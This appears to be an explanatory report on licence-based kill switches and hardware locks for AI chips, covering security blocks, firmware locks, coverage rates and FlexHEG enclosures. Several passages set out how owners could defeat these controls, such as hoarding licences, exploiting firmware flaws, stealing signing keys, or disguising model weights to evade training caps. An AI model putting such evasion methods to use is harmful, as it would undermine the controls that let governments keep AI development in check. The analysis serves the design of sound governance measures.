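| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than 80 times GPT-3's training | About 770 |

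A one-month licence is too long to stop a covert training project. With 10,000 H100s at full speed, the project could complete a run of 10^25 operations after being refused a renewal and have more than two weeks to spare. A one-hour licence would leave it very little computing time, but a network fault of 31 minutes could start shutting down lawful data centres. Training runs would suffer first, because chips that update one model in step must all be working, so the first chip whose licence expires can hold up the rest.

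Petrie suggests that licences last for days, long enough to restore communication by another route, such as satellite links or storage devices physically carrying the nonces and licences. The paper gives no figures on how long outages last, so this is a judgement. Three days would allow 10,000 H100s to perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations after a licence is refused, roughly a quarter of the 10^25 run. That seems tolerable if the aim is to stop smuggling or covert training, which may take weeks to discover anyway. It is far too slow to stop an AI system that is already breaking into other computers.

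The authoriser could give short licences to clusters large enough for frontier training and longer ones to smaller users, such as a hospital with a few dozen chips. It could also shorten everyone's licences when the danger seemed to be growing, but the change would take effect only as existing licences ran out. If it switched from monthly to daily licences on the first day of a crisis, the change could take 30 days to reach every chip.

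### Why unused allowance needs a cap

The table holds only if an owner can't save up allowance. Petrie's published rules add a specified amount for each valid licence and set no maximum. If an owner obtained a one-day licence every hour, the chip would gain 24 days of allowance each day and use one. After a month it would have 690 days saved, so it could run for almost two more years after a refusal.

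The authoriser could ration licences, but a chip that has just restarted has a legitimate need for a new one, and the authoriser may not be able to tell a real restart from an invented one. A cap inside the chip avoids this problem:

*new allowance = the smaller of (old allowance + licence) and the cap*

With a cap of one day, it doesn't matter how many one-day licences the owner collects and loads. The counter also has to stop at its maximum. An ordinary 47-digit counter starts again from zero when it overflows, so an honest owner who loaded two one-day licences in a row would have less than nine hours.

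Owners can also save licences outside the chip. This is a particular weakness of the firmware version, where licences are numbered files that the authoriser can issue in advance. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, regulators could demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used the earlier ones.

Random nonces limit the owner to one unused licence per security block, because each licence must be issued for the block's current nonce. But one unused licence is enough to double how long the chip can run after a refusal. The owner fills the allowance, obtains the next licence straight away, and loads it only when the allowance is nearly gone. The security block could prevent this by discarding a nonce if no licence for it is loaded within a few minutes. If a site exchanges nonces and licences by courier, the nonce would have to stay valid for the whole round trip, which adds that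 much time to the longest run after a refusal.

### What a restart costs

The allowance resets to zero when the chip powers on, so lawful owners as well as thieves lose whatever they had left. To keep the allowance through a loss of power, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but the owner could not. Otherwise the owner could save a copy of a full allowance, use it up, and restore the copy.

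According to Nvidia, a virtual machine running its software without a licence starts at full capability, slows down after 20 minutes, and after 24 hours can no longer run programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its chips. These times count from startup, so restarting the machine would seem to restore full speed. This is reasonable for a paying customer whose licence server is temporarily down, but a smuggler could keep restarting the machine to avoid the limits.

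Starting from zero protects against this, but a long licence then helps only when communications fail while the power stays on. A chip with 29 days left on its licence loses them all if its power fails for a second. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, backup generators can restart the servers, but the chips can't compute until someone sends out their nonces and brings back new licences. Routine maintenance has the same effect on a smaller scale. When a data centre with 10,000 chips restarts, it needs 10 million licences if each chip has 1,000 security blocks. An authoriser that could sign only 23,000 licences a second, the rate in the table, would need about seven minutes for that one site, and other sites would have to wait.

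Spare licences would ease the problem. Petrie's firmware version can store several on the chip and load the next one after a restart, although whatever was left on the old one is still lost. Each spare lets an owner restart the chip once more without requesting a new licence, but it also lets a dishonest owner run the chip for one more full licence period after being refused a renewal.

The same rule can shorten the wait for a shutdown. If the authoriser has refused new licences and the chips hold no spares, even a momentary power cut erases their remaining allowance. A government that controls the local electricity supply could therefore stop chips with month-long licences almost at once, unless the site has backup power.

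## Thousands of locks built into the silicon

If a chip had only one security block to check its licences, anyone who disabled that block could run the chip indefinitely. Petrie's September 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of blocks across each chip. Each block checks its own licences and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, so an attacker has to disable the blocks separately without damaging the circuits around them.

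### Why thousands

Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to succeed only once while the defender has to stop every attempt. Petrie wants to reverse this. Imagine a tool that disables a block cleanly 99% of the time and ruins the surrounding circuit the other 1%. It would almost always defeat a chip with one block. On a chip with 1,000 blocks it would ruin about ten circuits on average, and the chance of opening every block without damage would be:

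*0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000*

The 99% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the attempt to unlock each block succeeds or fails independently. A stolen signing key, or a design flaw shared by every block, would let an attacker unlock 1,000 blocks as easily as one.

Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to get past every block and in another that disabling most of them would be enough. The number needed depends on where the blocks are. Chipmakers routinely switch off defective cores and sell the rest of the chip, so a chip can do useful work without all its parts. An attacker who opened all the blocks in a tenth of the cores, and in the shared circuits those cores need, could use roughly a tenth of the chip. Blocks also can't protect a route that bypasses them. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks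 control every path along which the chip computes or moves data.

### Inside a security block

Each block contains a random number generator, a public key, a signature checker, a counter for the usage allowance, and the piece of essential logic it controls.

The signature checker uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used standard that does the same job as RSA with much shorter keys. The manufacturer fixes the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit's printed pattern. Antifuses could also hold the key, but somebody would have to write the key after manufacture and might write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose.

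A key in mask ROM is permanent. If someone steals the matching private key, the authoriser cannot switch existing chips to a new key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch. With mask ROM, though, each new key means changing at least one of the masks, the expensive stencils used to print the circuit. The paper does not estimate the cost of doing this.

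The essential logic can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first binary digit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. When the allowance reaches zero, the switch stops and the packets no longer arrive. Other blocks might add numbers. Because a neural network's calculations depend on one another, a few missing packets or wrong sums can spoil the result. The designer can also place the transistors for this logic right beside those that check the allowance, so anyone who cuts into the check risks destroying the logic too.

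### What the blocks cost

The silicon appears cheap. Petrie's estimate for an H100 has four steps:

1. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates.
2. At four transistors a gate, this makes 36,000 transistors, which the paper rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block.
3. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block adds 0.00005% to the total.
4. Ten thousand blocks add 400 million transistors, or 0.5%.

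The first step is too optimistic. The figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor with an area of 8,958 gate equivalents, a unit based on the size of a simple four-transistor gate. That processor only multiplies points on an elliptic curve, which is the hardest of several steps in checking a signature. *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) gives two designs for the complete check, which need 15,747 and 16,618 gate equivalents. The larger design needs about 66,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would use 0.8% as many transistors as an H100 contains.

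A modern version would probably be larger still. The 9,000-gate processor works with numbers of 163 binary digits, and the best general attack on a curve of that size takes about 2^81 steps. Wenger and Hutter's designs use 191 and 192 digits, which raises this to about 2^96. New systems commonly use 256 digits, which raises it to about 2^128, but longer numbers need more memory. The 10,000 blocks might then take up more than 1% of the chip's transistors, although a designer could reduce that share by using fewer blocks. The share of transistors is only a rough guide to the share of chip area, because chips pack memory more tightly than logic.

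Small signature checkers are slow. One of Wenger and Hutter's designs takes about 1.4 million clock cycles to check a signature, or 1.4 milliseconds at a billion cycles a second. This delay hardly matters, because all the blocks can check their licences at the same time while the chip keeps working on its existing allowance. The same design uses about 57 microjoules per check on an old manufacturing process. Ten thousand checks would use about 0.6 joules, roughly what an H100 uses in a millisecond at full power.

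More blocks also mean more licences. Petrie assumes 10,000 blocks per chip when estimating the silicon needed but 1,000 when estimating the number of licences, so the paper never gives both estimates for the same chip. The table gives both for a million chips that renew their licences twice a day.

| | 1,000 blocks a chip | 10,000 blocks a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an H100's transistors, Petrie's estimate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
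| Share with Wenger and Hutter's larger signature checker | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Nonce data each chip sends out per renewal | 16 kilobytes | 160 kilobytes |
| Signatures the authoriser must produce per second | About 23,000 | About 231,000 |

A standard technique called a Merkle tree could reduce the signing load. The authoriser would combine all of a chip's nonces into one fingerprint and sign only that. Each block would then receive the signature and a short chain of intermediate fingerprints (14 for 10,000 blocks), which together prove that its nonce was among those signed. A million chips would need only about 23 signatures a second, however many blocks each contained, but each block would have to store and check more data. Petrie does not discuss this option.

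The nonces take up 160 kilobytes a chip, more than the paper's estimate of about 10 kilobytes. Each 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so 10 kilobytes would cover only 625 blocks. The larger figure adds to the worry that nonces could carry secrets out of an offline data centre. If 10,000 chips each send out 160 kilobytes twice a day, about 1.2 terabytes of random-looking data leaves the site in a year. That is more than three times the size of GPT-3, at two bytes for each of its 175 billion weights. Nonces could carry secrets out only if someone had built the chips to hide data in them.

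### Mixing different kinds of block

Thousands of identical blocks would share any weakness in their design, so Petrie proposes putting several kinds on each chip. An attacker who breaks one kind still faces the others. The simplest change is to give the same circuit several physical layouts, so that an attacker has to work out where to cut into each one. Blocks could also use different signature methods, including some that should withstand quantum computers. Three other variants each avoid relying on something that the main design needs.

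The first is the stored-count block described earlier, which needs no random number generator. Several of these blocks would probably share the high-voltage supply that writes their counts, so disabling that supply could affect them all.

Another variant replaces public-key signatures with AES-256, a standard encryption method in which both sides hold the same secret key. The authoriser and the block each encrypt the block's nonce with the key, and the block compares the results. This protects the scheme in case quantum computers one day break ECDSA. But an attacker could now steal the key from the block or from the authoriser, which has to keep a copy. Petrie would give every block its own key, so that extracting one from a chip opens only one block, but stealing the authoriser's copies would open many more. At 32 bytes a key, the keys for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would take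 up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

Petrie's area figure for this variant is almost certainly wrong. The paper gives an area of 20 square micrometres (µm²), on a 40-nanometre manufacturing process, for an AES circuit protected against attackers who infer its key from its power use. It cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), whose abstract gives only a relative saving, of at least 55% in area over the best comparable scheme. A very small AES circuit described by Lan, of Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics, takes up 1,800 µm² on a 40-nanometre process, 90 times as much. That circuit has 657 gates, and at the same density 20 µm² would hold about seven.

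The variant still seems to need little chip area. Ten thousand circuits of Lan's size would cover 18 square millimetres, about 2% of an H100's area. If protecting the key tripled this and the H100's much finer process shrank it tenfold, which is probably cautious, the blocks would take up about 0.7% of the chip.

The last variant uses no cryptography, in case all the methods above prove flawed. While the chip is in a trusted facility, someone programs each block with 10,000 random binary digits and gives the authoriser a copy. The block's nonce then specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence has to contain the digits stored there. Petrie also mentions physical unclonable functions, circuits whose tiny manufacturing differences act as a fingerprint, as another possible source of the secret.

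Each licence reveals part of the secret, so these blocks would take monthly licences to slow the leak. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, including some for restarts. At worst, these licences would reveal 5,000 of the 10,000 digits. A new nonce would then require 25 unknown digits on average, which leaves 2^25, or about 34 million, possible answers. If each guess takes a second, trying them all takes a little over a year. This is the paper's estimate of how long the block would resist an attack with an average nonce.

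Some nonces would be much easier to answer. If half the digits are known, about one nonce in 6,500 requires 12 unknown digits or fewer. An attacker who can request a new nonce every second would find one in about two hours, then need just over an hour to try all 4,096 possible answers at the same rate. Some licences would use the same digits, so they would reveal closer to 3,900 digits than 5,000, but the search would still take only about a day. If the block issued a new nonce after every wrong guess, the attacker would need about a month in the worst case. Longer delays or a larger secret would also help. The one-year figure is not a safe minimum, whichever fix a designer chose.

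Breaking this variant would give the attacker one more month on those blocks, but the rest of the chip would stay locked. A mixture is therefore stronger than its weakest kind of block, as long as each kind controls something the chip needs. It also makes lawful use more fragile, because the chip can work only while every kind has a valid licence.

### What chip designers would have to take on

Petrie points out that modern chips already contain many IP blocks, which are ready-made circuit designs from outside suppliers, so adding another would be standard procedure. Scattering thousands of copies across the chip is harder, because each needs a place in the layout, connections to send out its nonce and bring in its licence, and a suitable piece of essential logic nearby.

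Timing limits where the blocks can go. The parts of a chip work in step with a clock, and at a billion ticks a second a signal has a billionth of a second to get through each stage. A block that has to approve an operation lengthens the signal's path, so Petrie would put blocks in stages that finish early. The designer can choose almost any operation that the chip cannot work without. The paper contains no simulation of how the blocks would affect speed.

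Factory testing creates another problem, which the paper does not mention. A factory powers up each chip several times to look for defects, and every power-up resets the allowance to zero. Either the factory gets a supply of licences, which makes production depend on the authoriser's service, or the chips have a test mode that works without a licence, which owners would later try to switch back on.

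The blocks can also fail. If one block in a million had a defect that made it reject valid licences, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks each would have at least one such defect. The manufacturer could switch off the affected core, as it does for other defects, but a bad block in a circuit that the whole chip shares might make the chip worthless. A fault that develops later would stop a chip already in use.

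A design mistake would be worse, because it could affect every chip at once and a software update might not fix it. Petrie argues that chipmakers can control this risk with the methods they already use successfully for other IP blocks. That is reasonable for ordinary defects, but unlike most circuits, a security block has to stop the chip whenever a licence is missing or wrong. If designers make the blocks stricter to resist attacks, the blocks will also be more likely to stop an honest owner's chip.

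### What exists so far

Petrie's paper is a preprint with a single author, and nobody is publicly known to have manufactured a chip with these blocks. The mistakes in its figures for licences, nonce data and circuit area suggest that nobody had yet checked the engineering closely, but they do not overturn its conclusion that the blocks would occupy little silicon.

Ma and Forzani cite further work by Petrie and Peter Drotos, a 2026 code repository called *Security Block Architecture*. Other engineers can examine the published code, but they cannot tell from it how well the blocks would withstand an attacker with a laboratory and a real chip.

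The closest thing to a working prototype uses a different design. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Forzani (2026) added a kill switch to two small graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Forzani worked in RTL, a detailed description of a circuit that engineers can simulate before it is manufactured. The switch accepted genuine commands and rejected replayed ones. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, around a thousandth of what Wenger and Hutter's circuit needs for an ECDSA signature, because the switch uses a shared secret key.

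Forzani's switch waits for an "off" command, so it is not a dead man's switch. It is also a single module, without the redundancy central to Petrie's design. However, Forzani estimates that the cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area, so 10,000 copies would need less than 1%. This supports Petrie's general claim about cost, at least for blocks with secret keys.

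Reviewers disagree about whether to spread the lock across the chip. Ansari sees redundancy as the design's strength and exposure as its weakness, because the blocks are all over the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. For international verification, Ansari favours a single processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. The two approaches can be combined, and Petrie lists enclosures among the extra protections for a chip with embedded blocks.

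Ma and Forzani object to shutting down whole chips because this also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Petrie's design has no single point of failure inside the chip, because it uses thousands of separate locks, but the authoriser is still one, however many blocks a chip has.

Petrie accepts that the design would also take substantial work and support from the leading AI chip designers. NVIDIA, the largest of them, opposes kill switches.

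## Firmware locks for existing chips, and how soon most chips would be covered

A firmware update could add a simpler lock to AI chips without changing their silicon. Petrie proposed this in April 2024, more than a year before the design with thousands of security blocks. The firmware lock would come within a year, and a stronger hardware lock would follow in two to four years. Both could use the same licence files, so an authoriser could reuse its procedures from the firmware lock for the hardware lock.

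### Offline licensing

The firmware lock is a form of offline licensing, which Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors described in a RAND working paper in January 2024. According to its subtitle, as reported in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper aimed to develop technical solutions that would exempt advanced chips from certain US export controls. A manufacturer that fitted the lock might be allowed to sell to more customers. "Offline" means the chip needs no permanent connection, so the scheme also works at sites cut off from the internet, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

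Besides the licence and the meter, RAND's scheme has a "throttling action", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes as limiting one or all of the chip's resources when the licence runs out. Which users run out first depends on what the meter counts. If it counts data passing between chips, a training run split across thousands of chips uses up its licence quickly, while a chip working alone uses very little. If it counts energy, heavy use drains the licence quickly whether or not the chips are working together.

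RAND's limit of 1% of normal performance would nearly stop large-scale training. Ten thousand unlicensed H100s would do the work of 100 licensed ones, so they would need more than three years for a run of 10^25 operations. They could still repeat the training of GPT-3 in about 36 days.

Petrie reduced the scheme to the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver quickly, in which an unlicensed chip refuses to compute at all. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but called this a rough guess because the internal designs of AI chips are not public. Barnett and colleagues were less confident and gave hardware-enabled controls as a class their lowest readiness grade, although that class includes sealed enclosures and other designs much harder to build than a firmware update. Nobody has publicly tested the estimate by building the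 lock.

### What the chip must already have

The firmware lock depends on three security features that a software update cannot add.

The first is the signature check at startup. Without it, an owner could load a copy of the firmware with the lock removed. The check also protects the authoriser's public key, because in Petrie's design the key is part of the signed firmware file.

The chip also needs protection against rollback, which means reinstalling signed firmware from before the lock existed. It stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and it rejects firmware with a lower number. Someone has to raise this minimum when the lock is first installed. Petrie would have the factory do this for new chips and ask owners to do it for older ones. The chip could then send the authoriser a signed report of the new minimum.

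The third feature is permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. It holds the minimum version number, a record of used licences, and an identity number for the chip. If owners could change the identity number, they could run thousands of chips on one licence. Even a chip that required a new licence at every start would need protected memory for the minimum version number.

Petrie's evidence that existing chips have these features comes from Nvidia's March 2024 product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the H100. The brief describes a device called the CEC, which checks the graphics processor's firmware before letting the processor start and provides rollback protection. Petrie infers the third feature, secure storage, because rollback protection requires a safe place to store the minimum firmware version. Ansari, drawing on RAND's paper, adds that Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during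 manufacture and that the chip can produce signed reports about its state.

This makes the firmware lock plausible on the H100, but the product brief does not state how much permanent memory is free or whether the firmware can reliably halt every kind of computation. Its wording also suggests that the CEC may be separate from the graphics processor, in which case an attacker might be able to bypass it without opening the processor. Manufacturers have mostly designed such features to protect a chip's user from outsiders, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists as an open question how well existing firmware checks would withstand attacks by the user.

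Less is publicly known about newer chips. Ansari's review, from April 2026, still uses the H100 as its main example. It reports that Nvidia planned for its next generation to extend confidential computing, which hides code and data from whoever runs the machine, from single chips to groups of chips. Nvidia has since begun shipping its Rubin generation. Nvidia's newer chips probably have at least the H100's protections, because customers want them for their own security, but only the manufacturer could confirm that a licence lock would fit. CNAS found in 2024 that AMD and Intel chips had many of the necessary features, and that Google already uses such features to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

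### One checking point

A firmware lock relies on a single check, so it lacks the protection of thousands of security blocks. The hypothetical tool described earlier, which works 99% of the time, would unlock about 9,900 of 10,000 chips with firmware locks.

An attacker may not need a tool for each chip. If one signed version of the firmware contains a flaw that lets the owner skip the licence check, anyone who learns of the flaw can use it on every chip that still accepts that version. The manufacturer can release a corrected version, but the flawed one keeps working on any chip whose minimum version number has not been raised. The authoriser could refuse licences to chips that have not installed the correction, but this would not stop an owner who has already used the flaw and no longer needs licences.

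A thief who steals the manufacturer's signing key, or a dishonest employee with access to it, can also bypass the lock by signing firmware that doesn't have one. This would work on every chip that accepts the manufacturer's firmware, even if the authoriser's own key were safe.

A blog post by struct (2024) compares these schemes to digital rights management (DRM), the locks that publishers put on films and games. The mechanisms are similar, but the consequences of breaking them are less so. Once one person breaks the lock on a film, everybody can copy it, whereas someone who unlocks a chip with laboratory equipment gains only that chip. A firmware flaw is much closer to the film case, because the method for exploiting it is a file that people can share.

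A firmware lock is easier to break than a lock in the silicon, but it is also easier to repair. The manufacturer can send out an update that corrects a mistake in the firmware or replaces an authoriser's stolen key. Neither is possible on a chip that has left the factory if the key is in mask ROM, as in Petrie's later design.

### What commercial locks show

In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, so that more of them would go to gamers. Miners defeated the limiter within about a year. This is the closest precedent for a restriction that a chipmaker imposes against the wishes of some owners.

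The limiter's defeat is weaker evidence against a licence lock than it first appears. The limiter had to recognise mining and leave games alone, so a miner could try to disguise mining as something else. A licence lock does not need to distinguish between workloads, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to build. The defeat does show that owners will put effort into removing a restriction that costs them money, and that a method found by a few people soon spreads to the rest. A data-centre AI chip is worth far more than a gaming card, so its owners would probably put in more effort.

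Intel On Demand, which sells customers the use of extra processor features, shows that a chipmaker can sell server hardware with licences built in. Documentation in the code repository *intel sdsi* describes a certificate of the hardware's state and another from its meter that a separate trusted component can verify. These certificates resemble the signed usage reports that an authoriser of AI chips would want.

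But Intel's processor still works without the extra features. A customer who cheated would save a fee but risk a dispute with an important supplier, so customers have little reason to hire experts in attacking hardware. The product has therefore probably never been tested against the kind of opponent that an AI off-switch has to stop. It also provides little evidence about what happens when a missing licence shuts down an entire data centre.

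### How fast locked chips would replace unlocked ones

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip carries a lock, that nobody updates the older ones, and that all of the older ones stay in use. The total computing power of all AI chips doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, the locked share of that total is:

*covered share = 1 − 2^(−t/d)*

After one doubling time, the total is twice what it was at the start, so half of it is new and locked. After two doubling times, three-quarters is locked, and after three, seven-eighths.

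Petrie's doubling time of 10 months comes from an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that covered only Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate for all major makers was seven months, with a likely range of six to eight (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every 7 months*, 2026). Growth has since slowed. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI found that new capacity was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year, compared with roughly six times in 2023.

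Nine months is the doubling time for the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter, but the formula requires the growth rate of total capacity. The two rates become the same once additions have grown steadily for long enough. Additions grew faster in 2023, so total capacity may still be doubling slightly faster than every nine months.

| Growth in computing power | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90% |
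|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 70% | 91% | 97% | 23 months |
| Doubles every 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% | 30 months |
| Doubles every 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% | 33 months |
| Production stays at its starting level | 48% | 65% | 73% | Nearly 10 years |

The last row starts from a nine-month doubling time and then assumes that makers keep producing the same amount each month. Quick coverage depends on production continuing to grow, which is far from certain. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips appear in the figures. If a government required a lock and also halted chip production, one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues examine, the share of chips covered would stop rising.

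Waiting also leaves much more computing power unlocked. If every maker had begun shipping locked chips in April 2025, a year after Petrie's proposal, about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power would have been locked by October 2026, given the nine-month doubling time.

### The time it takes to design a lock

The times in the table start when the first locked chips ship. CNAS estimated that a lock that needs new silicon would take 18 months to four years to develop before that point. Chipmakers would keep selling unlocked chips during that time.

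With a nine-month doubling time, the unlocked stock would quadruple during 18 months of development. Locked chips would take another two and a half years to reach 90% of the total, or four years altogether. If development took four years, the unlocked stock would grow about 40-fold, and 90% coverage would come after six and a half years. Nobody can be confident that such growth will last that long, but Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast in line with it, of a hundredfold increase between 2025 and 2030.

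According to Ansari, CNAS also allowed a further four years after development for the hardware to spread widely enough. The formula would put coverage above 97% by then, so four years is a cautious allowance if all makers start on the same day. Staggered starts would make it a realistic one.

A firmware lock that was ready in a year would leave about 2.5 times today's stock of chips unlocked, plus any that owners later unlocked through flaws in the firmware. This is the main argument for accepting a weaker lock first.

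### The chips that stay unlocked

The covered share can approach 100% even if every unlocked chip still exists. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power sold so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If every chip sold after that had carried a lock, the unlocked chips would have made up only 6% of total computing power three years later. The covert project that Petrie has in mind needs the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, which is less than 1/1,500 of that unlocked computing power.

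The share of chips covered is a reasonable guide to whether an unlicensed developer could keep up with the largest licensed ones, because the biggest training runs grow along with the total. It is much less useful for judging whether somebody could repeat a training run of today's size or run a stolen model, which requires knowing how many chips are unlocked and who has them.

Some old chips will break or become too expensive to run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips lasted for ever, so retirements do not change the covered share much. If half the old chips were out of use after three years, the unlocked share would fall from about 6% to 3%. But retired chips would still count towards that share unless they were destroyed. A data centre that replaces its H100s may sell them, and chips that work without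 a licence would be especially attractive to buyers who could not get one.

Updating the old chips would help much more. If owners updated half of them on the first day, the unlocked share would be half as large at every later date, so it would fall to any given level one doubling time, or nine months, sooner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by Kulp, Petrie and others, calls methods that work on existing chips "especially valuable" for this reason.

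Owners have little reason to install an update whose only effect on them is to make their chips depend on someone else's permission. Rollback protection cannot force them to, because it works only after the new version is installed. Petrie suggests a legal requirement or, failing that, making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. Large cloud companies would probably comply, since they need new chips every year, but these incentives would not work on smugglers, who have no warranty and no hope of approval. The update would therefore reach many of the chips held by responsible owners but miss most of the others. It would still be useful if the responsible owners' chips were later stolen.

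### Makers outside the scheme

The table assumes that every chipmaker takes part. If only some do, the covered share is smaller:

*covered share = participating makers' share of new computing power × (1 − 2^(−t/d))*

Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of AI computing power, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every 7 months*. If Nvidia alone fitted locks and kept a 60% share, coverage would reach 51% after two years and could never exceed 60%. Most of the remaining computing power comes from chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, and it is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, double that of the previous quarter's shipments. If Google's share kept growing, locks that excluded its chips would leave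 a larger share of computing power uncovered each year.

Rules in a few countries could cover all the American designers. CNAS points out that a small group of allies, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, holds the key positions in the supply chain for the most advanced chips. One way to persuade the makers is to exempt their chips from stricter export controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes applying such controls only to chips that lack certified security features, which could include offline licensing.

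Chinese makers are harder to include. Huawei designs its own AI chips, called Ascend, and would have no reason to fit a lock whose keys were held abroad. Its computing capacity is still comparatively small. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That gap limits what unlocked Chinese chips can do at the frontier, but a smaller site could still run a dangerous model. Locks on American chips might also narrow the gap by giving buyers who distrust the authoriser a reason to choose Huawei.

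China also has many foreign-made chips that no update is likely to reach. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts' estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, made less powerful to satisfy export rules, have reached the country through grey markets since October 2022. It also reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Neither figure is certain, and a downgraded chip does less work than an H100. Even so, the figures suggest that China has many times more unlocked chips than the 10,000 in Petrie's example, and its government could decide for itself how to use them.

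### Buying before the deadline

If locks are required from a set date, buyers have a reason to buy unlocked chips before then. Factories already struggle to meet demand, so the rush might not raise total production much. It could still change who gets the last unlocked chips, since the buyers who most wanted to avoid the lock would offer the highest prices.

The length of the notice matters more. If the stock of computing power doubles every nine months, makers sell one and a half times the existing stock in a year. A government that announced the rule a year in advance would therefore leave two and a half times as much computing power unlocked as one whose rule took effect at once. A silicon lock makes long notice unavoidable because everyone would know about it while engineers were still designing it, whereas a firmware lock could be ready before anyone announced a date.

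CNAS offers a partial solution, which is to require the security features early but use them only if needed. Chips would leave the factory with the lock installed but inactive, so the share of chips covered would grow without interrupting anyone's work. An owner could still refuse the message or update that activates the lock, unless the chip were built to stop working without that message or update. Buyers who fear the lock would also still worry about it while it was inactive, as Nvidia found when Chinese regulators questioned the company about the H20.

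## Sealed enclosures and partial limits instead of a full stop

An expired licence stops all work on a chip, both forbidden training runs and uses such as a hospital's scan analysis. Researchers have proposed two finer controls. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would check what a chip is computing and block only the work that breaks agreed rules. A design from Princeton University would keep the chip running but slow down the AI models on it.

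### What FlexHEG adds to a chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor. Two of the four authors worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. ARIA then commissioned a more detailed technical paper, which Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025. They call the smaller processor, which applies the rules, the guarantee processor. The enclosure keeps the chip's owner from tampering with it.

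Petrie's security blocks only count operations, but a guarantee processor has to determine what the operations are for. It could use the instructions going to the chip, the data going in and out, copies of the chip's memory, its performance counters and its power consumption. Some of this evidence is weaker. For instance, a skilled owner might fake a memory reading that passes through other components on its way to the guarantee processor.

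Petrie and Aarne therefore want to put the guarantee processor on the chip's only connection to the outside, an arrangement they call an interlock. The traffic there is also the best evidence about large training runs. A single chip just multiplies tables of numbers, so only the data flowing between chips shows whether a thousand of them are training one model or serving a thousand customers.

An interlock may be quickest to build into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because operators can replace the card without redesigning the AI chip. But the card would miss some traffic. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 chips exchange data over separate, faster links, so they could train a model together without sending that data through the card. The card could read the chips' memory instead, but an owner might be able to fake those readings.

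### How it would enforce a limit on training

Suppose the rules cap the training of any model at 10^26 operations. The guarantee processors would have to add up the work of thousands of chips without counting any of it twice. Petrie and Aarne suggest this method:

1. Every chip restarts with an empty memory and a count of zero.
2. Its guarantee processor counts the operations the chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each one performed.
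4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Keeping a separate entry for each chip avoids this double counting, because A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips already exchange.

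When the total reaches the limit, the guarantee processor blocks further work on that model. An owner might then save the weights, disguise them as ordinary training data and load them into a "new" run. To prevent this, an auditor could confirm where incoming data came from, or the guarantee processor could accept only data that had existed for, say, three months. With the three-month rule, reaching 10^27 operations would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months plus computing time (the paper gives 30 months). An honest developer with new data would face the same delay unless an auditor confirmed the data's origin.

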